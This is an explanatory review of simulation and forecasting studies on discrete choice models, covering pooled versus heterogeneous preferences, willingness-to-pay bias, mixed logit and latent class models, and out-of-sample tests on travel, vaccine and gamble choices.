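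Pooled scores also depend on which comparisons the developer happened to collect, as in the example of the car and the two buses, whereas majority rule and average utility do not. Shirali and colleagues found this sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the replies as options and estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. When all replies were sampled equally often, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. Average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each reply was sampled changed the Borda count's winner but not the ranking by average utility.

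## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

The distortion ratio gives the most harm that pooling can do in any population, but an economist with a few thousand survey answers usually wants to know how far off the estimates are likely to be. Real choices can't show this, because nobody knows what a commuter would truly pay to save an hour. Econometricians therefore simulate choices by people with known preferences and check whether a model fitted to those choices recovers the preferences.

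A simulation of this kind, called a Monte Carlo study, has four steps:

1. Write down a utility function with known taste weights and calculate the true willingness to pay from it.
2. Add a random part to the utility of every option and record the option with the highest total as the person's choice.
3. Fit several models to these choices as if the weights were unknown.
4. Repeat with new random draws, often 1,000 times, and compare the estimates with the truth.

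The repetitions separate systematic error from luck. A common summary is the relative bias,

$$\text{relative bias} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \frac{\widehat{\text{WTP}}_r - \text{WTP}}{\text{WTP}}$$

where $R$ is the number of repetitions, WTP is the true willingness to pay and $\widehat{\text{WTP}}_r$ is the estimate in repetition $r$. A relative bias of −10% means that the estimates are 10% too low on average.

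The results hold for people who choose like the simulated ones. In the willingness-to-pay studies below, every simulated person weighs every attribute in every choice, and the random part of utility has the distribution that the fitted models assume. Real people skip attributes and get tired, and these simulations leave out any error this causes.

### Straight lines for curved preferences

*How wrong can you be?* (Torres, Hanley and Riera, 2010) and *Incorrectly accounting for preference heterogeneity in choice experiments* (Torres, Colombo and Hanley, 2014) both took their questions from a survey of beach users in Santa Ponça Bay, Mallorca. The survey described a beach by the cloudiness of its water, the length of algal blooms, crowding and cost.

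The 2010 study simulated 600 people, each of whom chose six times between two hypothetical beaches and the beach in its current state. Cloudiness could be 2, 4 or 6, and its current level was 6. Torres and colleagues simulated four true effects of cloudiness on utility: a straight line, a slight curve, a strong curve and a series of steps. They fitted each set of choices with a straight-line model, a model with a squared term, and a model with a separate utility for each level. The table shows how the straight-line model did when everyone had the same cost weight.

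| True effect of cloudiness | True value of going from 6 to 2 | Error of linear model, 6 to 2 | Error of linear model, 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.50 euros | 0% | 0% |
| Slightly curved | 6.00 euros | −2% | +17% |
| Strongly curved | 7.50 euros | −7% | +180% |
| Steps | 10.60 euros | −1% | +5% |

The quadratic model stayed within 0.2% of the truth in all eight cases.

The strongly curved utility is $-5.5x + 0.5x^2$, where $x$ is cloudiness, and the cost weight is −0.8 per euro. Reducing cloudiness from 6 to 4 adds 1 unit of utility, worth 1.25 euros, while reducing it from 4 to 2 adds 5 units, worth 6.25 euros. The fitted linear model values both steps equally, at about 3.50 euros each, which produces the 180% error for the step from 6 to 4. If a council could make that improvement for 2 euros a person and relied on the linear model, it would go ahead, and each person would lose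 0.75 euros of net value.

The linear model gets the total for both steps nearly right because the slope of a line through three evenly spaced levels depends mostly on the outer two. An analyst who checked only the full clean-up would therefore think the model caused almost no distortion.

The quadratic model's extra flexibility added little error when the true preferences were linear. For the change from 6 to 4, truly worth 5.25 euros, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.09 euros with the linear model and 0.13 with the quadratic one. When the true preferences were strongly curved, the linear model's typical error on the same change was 2.25 euros. A straight line is a special case of a quadratic, so with 3,600 choices the quadratic model can estimate an unnecessary squared term as close to zero. The linear model has no squared term, so it can't fit a curve however much data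 is available.

Torres and colleagues conclude that a quadratic or level-by-level form is a good option whatever the true effect. Their design makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. A parabola can pass through any three points, so with three levels the quadratic model can match every possible pattern, including the steps. They mention that five levels gave similar results but don't report the figures. A parabola could not match a preference with a sharp threshold among five levels.

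### Unequal sensitivity to cost

Willingness to pay is a gain in utility divided by the cost weight, so its average depends heavily on how that weight varies between people. In the linear case, the full clean-up adds 8.4 units of utility. Someone with a cost weight of 0.8 (ignoring the minus sign) would pay 10.50 euros for it, someone with 0.4 would pay 21 euros, and someone with 1.2 would pay 7 euros. The last two people also have an average cost weight of 0.8, but they would pay 14 euros on average.

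To see what happens when an analyst overlooks this, Torres and colleagues drew cost weights from a lognormal distribution (a skewed one with no negative values) with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. They then fitted models with the correct distribution, with a single cost weight for everyone, and with a triangular distribution. These are the relative biases for the full clean-up:

| True effect | Fitted effect | Correct cost distribution | One cost weight | Triangular distribution |
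|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | −1.5% | −5.7% | +11.3% |
| Linear | Quadratic | −1.7% | −6.0% | +11.3% |
| Strongly curved | Linear | −8.7% | −11.0% | −3.0% |
| Strongly curved | Quadratic | −1.3% | −5.9% | +4.9% |

Torres and colleagues report that assuming equal sensitivity to cost magnifies the errors from a wrong functional form by a factor of up to 3.5. That factor comes from cases like the second row, where the initial error was tiny. In the third row, where the wrong functional form causes a substantial error, the assumption increases it by about a quarter. The effects of the two mistakes seem more additive than multiplicative.

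The two errors can also partly cancel, because the triangular distribution raises the estimates and the straight line lowers them. When preferences are strongly curved, the model that gets both wrong has an error of −3.0%, compared with −8.7% for the model that gets only the curve wrong. Correcting the curve alone would change the error from −3.0% to +4.9%, which is slightly further from the truth.

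A single cost weight caused a larger error in the estimate for the smaller improvement, from 6 to 4. Even with the correct quadratic form, this estimate was 39% too low for strongly curved preferences, compared with 1% when the model had the right cost distribution. So ignoring differences between people can distort the estimated shape of a curve they all share.

In a further test, cost weights varied much more, and the true average value of the full clean-up in the linear case rose to about 39 euros. Models with one cost weight underestimated the value by about half, whichever form they used for cloudiness. Models with a lognormal distribution were 4% to 8% too low. With the triangular distribution, the relative bias ranged from −265% to +108%, probably because some estimated cost weights came close to zero. Torres and colleagues describe the extra variation as differences in choice sharpness,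 but they applied it only to the cost weight. True differences in sharpness would scale all the weights equally and so cancel out of willingness to pay.

### Attributes that interact

All the fitted models add up separate effects of each attribute. To test that restriction, Torres and colleagues simulated people for whom cloudy water is worse when algal blooms last longer. The joint effect on utility is

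$$-2.1\, x^{\delta} z^{1-\delta}$$

where $x$ is cloudiness, $z$ is the length of the bloom in weeks, and $\delta$ is 0.8 or 0.2. An additive model gives clear water the same value however long the bloom lasts. The table compares the linear model's estimate for the full clean-up with the true values, again with equal cost weights.

| Length of bloom | True value, δ = 0.8 | Linear model | True value, δ = 0.2 | Linear model |
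|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 9.76 euros | 9.05 euros | 3.91 euros | 3.41 euros |
| 6 weeks | 9.21 euros | 9.05 euros | 3.11 euros | 3.41 euros |
| 3 weeks | 8.02 euros | 9.05 euros | 1.78 euros | 3.41 euros |

With δ = 0.8 and a six-week bloom, the estimate is only 2% too low, a smaller error than the linear model's for strongly curved but additive preferences. Torres and colleagues take this as evidence that the type of interaction matters more than whether there is one. The error also depends on the length of the bloom, since a single estimate is close to the true value at some lengths and far from it at others. With δ = 0.2 and a three-week bloom, the estimate is nearly double the true value.

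Adding a squared term hardly changes any of these estimates, and it slightly increases the error when δ = 0.2 and the bloom lasts three weeks. Extra flexibility helps only if it matches the structure of the true preferences.

### Two groups or a continuous spread

In 2014, Torres and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst gets the pattern of differences between people wrong. They simulated 240 people making six choices each, in two versions. In one, the weights on cloudiness and algal blooms followed lognormal distributions. In the other, people belonged to one of two classes, with probabilities that depended on their age, education and membership of an environmental organization. The taste weights imply that people in the more demanding class would pay 24.75 euros for a cleaner and less crowded beach, and people in the other class would pay 12.75 euros.

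Their measure of error looks at individuals, so underestimates for some people can't offset overestimates for others:

$$\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \left(\frac{\widehat{\text{WTP}}_i - \text{WTP}_i}{\text{WTP}_i}\right)^2$$

Here $I$ is the number of people. The table gives this mean squared proportional error, averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

| Fitted model | True tastes continuous | True tastes in two classes |
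|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit, lognormal | 0.037 | 0.106 |
| Mixed logit, triangular | 0.037 | 0.100 |
| Latent class, two classes | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| One set of weights | 0.143 | 0.428 |

An error of 0.026 corresponds to a typical miss of 16% of a person's true willingness to pay, and 0.428 to a miss of 65%. For the two-class population, one set of weights therefore gives about 16 times the error of the correct model. (Torres and colleagues write 21, but their own figures give 16.)

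Ignoring differences between people can't explain all of that error, because a model that gave everyone the true average of 19.37 euros would have an error of at most 0.15. So the estimates from one set of weights must often be far from the true average.

A model that allows for the wrong kind of variation in tastes is much better than one that allows for none. Fitting a two-class model to continuously varying tastes raises the error by half, while fitting a continuous model to two classes quadruples it. Torres and colleagues conclude that the latent class model is safer when the analyst can't tell which pattern is right.

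The size of the classes changes the picture considerably:

| Fitted model | 28% in the demanding class | 55% | 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class, two classes | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Mixed logit, lognormal | 0.057 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| Mixed logit, triangular | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| One set of weights | 0.137 | 0.428 | 0.262 |

When only 28% of people are demanding, most values are low, with a tail of higher ones. A lognormal distribution has roughly this shape, so the lognormal mixed logit loses much less.

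With continuous tastes, the results depend on how widely the tastes vary. When Torres and colleagues tripled the variance of the two taste weights, the error rose to 0.048 for the correct model, 0.079 for the model with two classes and 0.392 for the model with one set of weights. The triangular mixed logit had matched the correct model until then, but its error rose to 0.405. Its flexibility did not help once its assumed distribution no longer resembled the true one.

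The comparison favours the latent class model in two ways. Torres and colleagues tried several sets of true weights and class shares for the two-class population and kept those with which the latent class model performed best. Its estimation failed when they tried shares of exactly 25%, 50% or 75%. The latent class model also used people's age, education and membership to predict their class, while the mixed logit did not use this information. Part of the mixed logit's error on the two-class population may come from this difference. The ranking of the two models is therefore less secure than the finding that one set of weights does worst in nearly every comparison.

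### Tastes with several peaks

A mixed logit with a normal distribution assumes that the distribution of tastes has a single peak. Scarpa, Franceschinis and Thiene (2020), in *Logit mixed logit under asymmetry and multimodality of WTP*, found 89 papers in five environmental economics journals that used this model between 2012 and 2019. They compared the normal mixed logit with a newer model, the logit-mixed logit, that lets the data determine the shape of the distribution.

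The newer model lays a grid over the possible tastes and estimates how common each grid point $\beta_r$ is:

$$P(\beta_n = \beta_r) = \frac{\exp\big(\gamma \cdot g(\beta_r)\big)}{\sum_{s} \exp\big(\gamma \cdot g(\beta_s)\big)}$$

The functions in $g$ may be polynomials, steps or connected line segments, and the estimated parameters $\gamma$ raise or lower the distribution in different places. The more functions the analyst includes, the more peaks the distribution can have. A second, standard logit formula then gives the choice probabilities for each set of tastes.

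Scarpa and colleagues simulated between 70 and 1,960 people who chose between options with two yes-or-no attributes and a price. In one version, willingness to pay for the second attribute had two peaks, with 60% of people disliking it and 40% liking it. The table shows the mean squared error in the estimated average for this attribute when each person made four choices.

| People | Mixed logit, normal | Logit-mixed logit, 48 parameters |
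|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.301 | 0.445 |
| 210 | 0.281 | 0.312 |
| 490 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| 980 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| 1,960 | 0.104 | 0.046 |

Across the experiments, the flexible model always had less bias, but in small samples its estimates varied so much that the simpler model came closer to the truth. One extra parameter did almost no harm with the quadratic curve, but with 48 parameters and 70 people, too much flexibility is a bigger mistake than too little. Scarpa and colleagues estimate that the two models are equally accurate at a sample size between about 500 and 1,000 people, depending on how widely tastes vary around each peak. Asking each person eight questions instead of four hardly changed that sample size.

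The average also hides the largest distortion. True preferences for the second attribute peaked at −1.78 and 1.69. With 1,960 people, the most flexible logit-mixed logit estimated peaks at −1.66 and 1.70, but the normal mixed logit estimated a single peak at 0.18, a value that hardly anyone in the population held. A government relying on the normal mixed logit would conclude that the public mildly favoured a project when people were in fact divided between firm opponents and firm supporters.

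The number of parameters limits how many peaks the flexible model can find. When the true distribution had three, versions with 12 parameters found two and versions with 48 found all three. But every simulated population had at least two peaks, so the study doesn't test how often the model would find peaks that aren't there. That matters for the study's real data, a survey of 832 households about tap water near Vicenza, Italy, because the true number of peaks is unknown. The normal mixed logit gave one peak for every attribute, while the flexible model gave one or two with 22 parameters and up to three with 44 or more.

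### Finding the segments

Marketers often want to know which customers belong together, so that they can offer each group its own product. *Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit* (Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin, 2025) tested how accurately the three models sort simulated consumers into such groups. The latent class model beat the mixed logit and the hybrid of the two only when there were two segments, even though it seems well suited to the task because it gives each person a probability of belonging to each class.

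Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin used the latent class model and the hybrid to estimate each person's taste weights, with shrinkage, and then grouped people with similar weights. When preferences varied more, these groups were more accurate than the models' predicted classes. This result limits how far the advice from the beach study extends, because Torres and colleagues simulated only two classes and measured willingness to pay instead of class membership.

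An older simulation, *Metric Conjoint Segmentation Methods*, compared nine ways of finding segments. Most methods that estimated preferences and segments together did better than those that first estimated each person's preferences and then grouped people, and a latent class procedure did best. However, the methods differed little in predictive accuracy, so prediction alone gave little reason to prefer one. The number of segments, the noise and the variety within segments affected the results considerably more than the number of respondents.

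An analyst also has to decide how many classes to allow. *Implications of Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Analysis* (Martínez-Cruz, 2013), a University of Maryland dissertation, found that about 40% of published applications relied only on the researcher's judgment to choose the number. In simulations, models with too few classes tended to underestimate willingness to pay. Models with the true number were right on average, but in a typical sample their estimates could still be further from the truth than those from models with too few classes.

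### Comparing estimates without knowing the truth

Outside a simulation, researchers often fit a simple and a complex model to the same data and compare the estimates. Agreement between them doesn't prove that the simple model does no harm, because the true preferences are unknown. Martínez-Cruz collected 204 such pairs of estimates from 20 published studies. On average, willingness to pay estimated with one set of weights for everyone was between 91% and 96% of the figure from a mixed logit or latent class model, depending on what people were paying for.

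Five of the studies set out to compare models, and in nearly all of their 51 pairs the simple model's estimate fell within the complex model's 95% confidence interval. This agreement is less reassuring because those intervals were often very wide. In one pair, from a study by Greene and Hensher, the mixed logit's estimate of 7.36 was almost three times the simple model's 2.52, but its standard error was 3.01, so its interval still included the lower figure.

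To find the cause of this pattern, Martínez-Cruz simulated 2,000 people who twice chose between staying at home and visiting one of two parks, which differed in travel cost and quality. Tastes fell into three classes in one population and followed normal distributions in the other two, with the weights on cost and quality correlated in only one of those two. All three had the same average tastes and the same amount of variation. The study measured willingness to pay for a small improvement in quality everywhere, for a 25% improvement at one option, and for keeping an option that would otherwise disappear.

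In all nine combinations of population and measure, the 95% interval from the simple model, which uses one set of weights, missed the true value. The intervals from the mixed logit and latent class models always included it but were much wider. For the value of keeping an option in the three-class population, the mixed logit's estimates were so spread out that their range contained all of the simple model's wrong estimates. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that the simple one is right, because the complex one's estimates may be too imprecise to show a difference.

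Among the models whose intervals included the true values, the latent class model had the narrowest intervals. It also had the smallest average error, even when tastes followed a normal distribution. The simple model had the largest average error, but a mixed logit with uncorrelated weights was nearly as far off. Each simulated data set contained 4,000 choices, more than either of the beach studies used, so an analyst with an ordinary survey would probably find it even harder to tell the models apart by their estimates.

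## Tests on choices the model has not seen

Because nobody knows real people's true preferences, analysts usually judge a model by how well it forecasts held-out choices. A model that omits something important about those preferences should forecast worse, but whether it does depends on whose choices it forecasts and how much the new options differ from the old ones.

### Better fit without better forecasts

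*Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025, revised November 2026) compares simple and rich models on two data sets. The first has 11,022 trips by 373 people, recorded by a phone app. They travelled by car, bus, rail, taxi or bicycle, or on foot. The second has 12,882 choices by 2,147 people in the UK, who each chose six times between two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccination. Each vaccine had a free version with a waiting time and a paid version.

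Hess and van Cranenburgh split the people into five groups and held out each group in turn to test forecasts for new people. They also held out everyone else's last four trips in the travel data, or last choice in the vaccine data, to test forecasts for people whose earlier choices they had used to fit the model. On each data set, they compared two models without random differences in taste with seven that include them. The table shows results for four of these models on the travel data.

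| Model | Log-likelihood in estimation | New people: average probability of the chosen option | New people: log score | Known people, using their earlier trips: average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | −3,236 | 0.778 | −0.440 | 0.774 |
| Latent classes | −2,552 | 0.766 | −0.443 | 0.825 |
| Mixed logit | −2,251 | 0.739 | −0.450 | 0.857 |
| Logit-mixed logit | −2,179 | 0.762 | −0.437 | 0.855 |

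The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the choices people made, so a number closer to zero means a better fit. The mixed logit has a log-likelihood 986 points higher than the multinomial logit, which amounts to about 14% more probability per trip. But for new people, the multinomial logit gives the chosen option the highest average probability of the four models.

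That average overstates its lead, because it rewards overconfidence. If 70% of people drive, a forecast of 70% earns an average probability of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. The log score averages the logarithms of the same probabilities and is highest when the forecast matches the true share. On that measure the four models are nearly level, and the mixed logit's disadvantage is about 1% less probability per trip. The travel data therefore show that a much better fit brought no advantage in forecasting new people's choices, but they don't show that the simplest model forecasts much better.

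The vaccine data show a similar pattern. The simple model there is a nested logit, which treats the four vaccine options as closer substitutes for one another than for no vaccination. Letting its weights vary between people improved the fit by 1,475 points. For new people, however, the average probability fell from 0.336 to 0.335, and the log score rose only from −1.301 to −1.284.

The first version of the study, Hess and van Cranenburgh's *Flexibility without foresight* (2025), used a slightly different sample of 11,346 trips by 400 people. The mixed logit had a log-likelihood of −2,605, compared with −3,789 for the multinomial logit, but the multinomial logit again gave the highest average probability for new people.

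### Why differences between people average out

Hess and van Cranenburgh explain the gap with an example. Half the population picks the first of two options 90% of the time, and the other half picks it 10% of the time. A model that includes both types predicts a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% chance that a new person picks the first option. A model that assumes everyone has the same preferences also predicts 50%.

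The two models' forecasts differ once a person has made a choice. Someone who picked the first option probably belongs to the first type, so the richer model raises its forecast that they will pick the first option again to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two such choices its forecast is 89%, while the simple model's is still 50%.

The usual way of fitting a mixed logit gives it credit for these later forecasts. For person $n$, the analyst maximizes the expression on the left, while a test on strangers, one choice at a time, uses the expression on the right:

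$$\log \int \prod_t P(c_{nt} \mid \beta)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \log \int P(c_{nt} \mid \beta)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

Here $c_{nt}$ is the person's $t$-th choice. On the left, the model multiplies the probabilities of the person's choices before averaging over tastes. In the example, this gives picking the first option twice a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. On the right, the model averages over tastes separately for each choice and then multiplies, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the simple model.

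Subtracting one expression from the other measures how much of the fit comes from the similarity between a person's choices. Hess and van Cranenburgh use this to split the mixed model's gain in fit over the simple one:

| Gain in log-likelihood | Travel | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| From the similarity between a person's choices | 1,114 | 1,375 |
| From predicting single choices | −128 | 100 |
| Total | 986 | 1,475 |

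Similarity accounted for more than 90% of the gain in all 14 comparisons, seven on each data set. The gap between the two expressions exists even when the model is correct and the analyst knows its true parameters, so overfitting can't explain this result.

### When habit looks like taste

Averaging can cancel the mixed logit's advantage in predicting choices for new people, but it can't explain the loss of 128 points on single trips. With enough data, a correct mixed logit would predict single choices at least as well as the multinomial logit.

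In a mixed logit, fixed tastes are the only reason a person's choices resemble one another. But someone who cycles to work will usually cycle home, because the bicycle is at work. The model can reproduce this pattern only by exaggerating how much people's preferences for each way of travelling differ.

To measure the exaggeration, Hess and van Cranenburgh refitted the same mixed logit by maximizing the expression on the right. The table compares the estimated spread (standard deviation) of people's liking for four ways of travelling relative to the car, setting aside time and cost.

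| | Fitted to each person's whole sequence | Fitted to single choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 4.51 | 2.58 |
| Bus | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Rail | 2.54 | 0.07 |
| Walking | 1.65 | 0.01 |

The version fitted to single choices forecasts new people's trips better, with an average probability of 0.781 and a log score of −0.424, but its spreads may still be wrong. Single choices carry little information about how people differ, so the estimated spreads are noisy, and it's hard to believe that people vary as little in their liking for buses as this version estimates. Neither column can be taken as the true spread.

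The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Hess and van Cranenburgh simulated 20 data sets in which people's tastes were fixed and followed the estimated distribution exactly. On these data, fitting to sequences instead of single choices lowered the log-likelihood by 34 points on average, compared with 242 on the corresponding real data. The loss also grew with the number of trips per person. With two trips each, the mixed logit gave new people's choices a slightly higher average probability than the multinomial logit did, but with five or more it gave them a lower one.

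Habit may not be the only cause. Hess and van Cranenburgh tested this on one of the five splits by adding each person's previous choice to the model. This removed only about a fifth of the similarity and widened the gap between the two sets of estimates. Errors in the recorded times and costs, or a wrong assumption about the shape of the taste distribution, could also contribute.

This finding qualifies the simulation results that favoured models with varied tastes. The simulated people had fixed tastes and no habits, so a mixed logit could correctly attribute all the similarity between each person's choices to taste.

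### Forecasts for people the model knows

The richer models win clearly when they can use a person's earlier choices. By Bayes' rule, each set of taste weights becomes more probable if it makes those choices likely:

$$f(\beta \mid c_{n1}, \dots, c_{nT}) \;\propto\; f(\beta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(c_{nt} \mid \beta)$$

The forecast then averages over this updated distribution. For travellers with a median of 23 earlier trips, this raised the mixed logit's average probability from 0.735 to 0.857. The multinomial logit stayed at 0.774 because it has a single set of weights and therefore no distribution to update.

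Observing a few of a person's choices improves the mixed model's predictions of later ones. For travellers outside the estimation sample, one observed trip raised the mixed logit's average probability by 6 percentage points, and three raised it by 9. On the fourth trip, the average was 0.815 for the mixed logit and 0.762 for the multinomial logit. In the vaccine data, using five earlier choices raised the mixed model's average probability on the sixth from 0.330 to 0.465, compared with 0.357 for the nested logit.

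These gains can appear even when the similarity comes from habit rather than taste. A model that mistakes habit for preference will still forecast the next trip well as long as the habit lasts, but it may go wrong when something breaks the habit, such as the traveller moving house.

### Market shares

Transport planners and health officials often care more about the share of people who choose each option than about individual choices. When the models predicted these shares for new people in the travel data, the typical error was 1.4 percentage points for the multinomial logit and 1.9 for the mixed logit. All the models had similar errors for new people's vaccine choices.

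The result was very different for the last vaccine question, which was the same for everyone. The free vaccines had long waits and the paid ones had high fees, so these values were at the edge of the survey's range. The nested logit predicted that 83% would choose a free vaccine, and its mixed version predicted 72%. The actual share was 72%.

Even so, the nested logit gave the chosen option a higher average probability, because it put more weight on the options that most people chose. Hess and van Cranenburgh caution that this was a single question and that respondents always saw it last, when they may have been tired or more practised. But it was the study's only test in which the attributes changed sharply, and the two models' forecasts for the same population differed by 11 percentage points.

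### Flexible models of choices between gambles

Besides letting preferences differ between people, researchers can make a model more flexible by relaxing the formula that turns an option's attributes into utility. They have tested relaxed formulas most thoroughly on choices between gambles, where the attributes are just sums of money and their probabilities.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. The largest earlier data set had fewer than 300. They trained models on about 9,000 of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The simpler models give gamble $A$ the value

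$$V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\, w(p_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a possible payoff, $p_i$ its probability, $u$ the subjective value of money and $w$ the subjective weight of a probability. Expected utility theory sets $w(p) = p$, while prospect theory lets people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. Instead of choosing formulas for $u$ and $w$, Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn the best curves from the data.

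| Model | What it allows | Pairs in which it predicts the more popular gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any curve for the value of money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Any curves for money and probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, weighted according to both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |

Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other reduced forecast error the most. A model that gives each option a single score can't do this, but the restriction only modestly reduces the share of popular choices it predicts.

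With as few pairs as in earlier experiments, a standard modern version of prospect theory beat the version in the table, but with more data the order reversed. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) had already attributed the unclear benefits of machine learning in this field to scarce data in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. A simple model may therefore succeed on a few hundred problems only because richer models have too little data to learn from.

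#### Theory as a starting point

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of an open competition that tested which models work with limited data. Teams received people's choices in 210 problems and predicted the choice rates in 60 new ones. The paper scores each of the 20 submitted models by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

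The winner scored 23.7. It combined a machine-learning algorithm with BEAST, a psychological model in which people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the chance of regretting their choice. The algorithm received the details of each problem, BEAST's predictions, and measures of the separate tendencies behind those predictions. The best model without machine learning scored 22.7, and the only model without behavioural theory scored 15.2.

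Supplying a theory's predictions in this way regularizes the algorithm but still lets it depart from the theory where the data disagree. In practice it departed little, and the winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's. In a later test on problems without feedback, with 182 training problems, the algorithm could not make up for a weaker theory. BEAST scored 15.2 alone and 16.8 with machine learning, while a version of prospect theory scored 7.2 and 7.6.

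Theory still helps when the data set is large. In a later abstract with the same title, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues report that the winning model also outperforms deep-learning models on large data sets. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), recommends anchoring predictions on theory even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly.

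### Moving a model to a new setting

The competition drew its new problems from the same range as the old ones. An economist may instead estimate attitudes to risk in one experiment and use them to predict choices in another, with different people and stakes. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tests whether simple economic models or flexible algorithms do better at this.

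Andrews and colleagues used 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers. The subjects had stated the sure sum they considered as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. Andrews and colleagues compared one-parameter expected utility and four-parameter prospect theory with two flexible algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the lotteries into small sets and predicts one value for each set.

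Within a group, the flexible algorithms did slightly better. Both algorithms had lower errors than the two economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

Andrews and colleagues then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the test group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse than prospect theory's.

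A further test suggests that the flexible algorithms had trouble with new lotteries, rather than having learned the quirks of particular people. Thirty of the groups came from one study that used almost the same lotteries in 30 countries. Among these groups, the models' transfer errors were nearly indistinguishable.

Andrews and colleagues give an example in which people value a 50% chance of 10 dollars at 3 dollars. A decision tree trained on only this lottery predicts 3 dollars for every lottery, while an expected utility model uses the 3-dollar value to estimate how strongly people dislike risk. Both models predict 3 dollars for the same lottery in another group, so both are off by a dollar if that group values it at 4. Their predictions differ for a lottery that pays 20 dollars with probability 10% and 10 dollars otherwise, which people value at 11 dollars. Expected utility predicts just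 under 11 dollars, while the tree still predicts 3, even though the lottery pays at least 10.

The real failures fit this account. In three of the groups, the probabilities varied but the prizes did not. Based on a simple rule fitted to the results, the random forest's error is about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of these groups, and 1.4 times after training on any other group. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap.

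Choosing the algorithms' settings by cross-validation within the training group, the usual safeguard against excess flexibility, made transfer worse than keeping the default settings. Cross-validation selects the amount of flexibility that works best for more choices of the same kind, which may be too much for choices of another kind.

A restriction can therefore improve forecasts for new options if it is roughly true across settings. The restriction here was that one curve for money and one for probability govern all lotteries. Results on the vaccine question also suggest that this condition matters, because requiring one set of weights for everyone did little harm on ordinary questions but a lot on an unusual one.

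### Equal accuracy, different preferences

Average accuracy on held-out choices is too blunt a measure to show that two models with equal scores have learned the same preferences, or that the simpler one has lost nothing.

*Trade-offs.* If the true probability of a choice is $p$ and a model is off by a small amount $\delta$, its expected log score falls by about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The loss depends on the square of the error, so moderate errors lower the score very little. The commuter with weights of −0.4 per dollar and −0.1 per minute values an hour at 15 dollars, and accepts a trip that is five minutes faster and costs 1.25 dollars more half the time. A model that puts the time weight at −0.06 values the hour at only 9 dollars, but it still predicts that the commuter accepts 45% of the time. Its log score falls by 0.005 per choice. Over 1,000 such choices, the expected loss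 is 5 log-likelihood points, with chance variation of about 3 points either way, so a test of that size could easily miss a 40% error in the value of time.

*Minorities.* Suppose 5% of travellers find stairs very hard and choose a station with a lift over a similar station without one 95% of the time. The other 95% of travellers don't care and choose each station half the time. A model with one utility function predicts that 52.25% choose the lift, which is the right probability for a traveller the analyst knows nothing about. If the analyst knew who found stairs hard, a model using that information would still guess 52.25% of choices correctly, because no model can do better than chance for the indifferent majority.

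With a cost weight of −0.4 for everyone, the lift is worth 7.36 dollars a trip to the minority, or 37 cents a trip averaged over all travellers. The pooled model's estimate is 23 cents. If the lift costs 30 cents a trip, the city would wrongly decide against building it based on that estimate.

Repeated choices would reveal who is in the minority, since someone who picks the lift ten times out of ten has a 97% chance of belonging to it. A test that scores whole sequences of choices can therefore detect differences that a test on single choices misses, although the travel data show that these differences can be habits rather than tastes.

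*Rare options and unusual people.* Cycling accounts for 3.4% of the trips in the travel data, so a model that gave every cycling trip a probability of zero would lose at most 3.4 percentage points of average probability. In the first version of their study, Hess and van Cranenburgh found that all seven models were similarly poor at predicting the less popular options, which partly explains their equal accuracy.

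In the revised study, adding age, sex and income to the multinomial logit raised its average probability for new people from 0.778 to 0.782 but lowered its log score from −0.440 to −0.589. The drop came from one of the five splits, in which a few people had a combination of traits that was rare in the estimation sample, and the model gave some of their choices a probability below one in a million.

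The experiments contain signs that the problem in these examples does occur. The two ways of fitting the mixed model to the vaccine data gave log scores of −1.284 and −1.280 for new people, yet the estimated spread of people's liking for paid vaccines was more than four times as large in one as in the other. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, but the log scores hardly distinguish the two fits.

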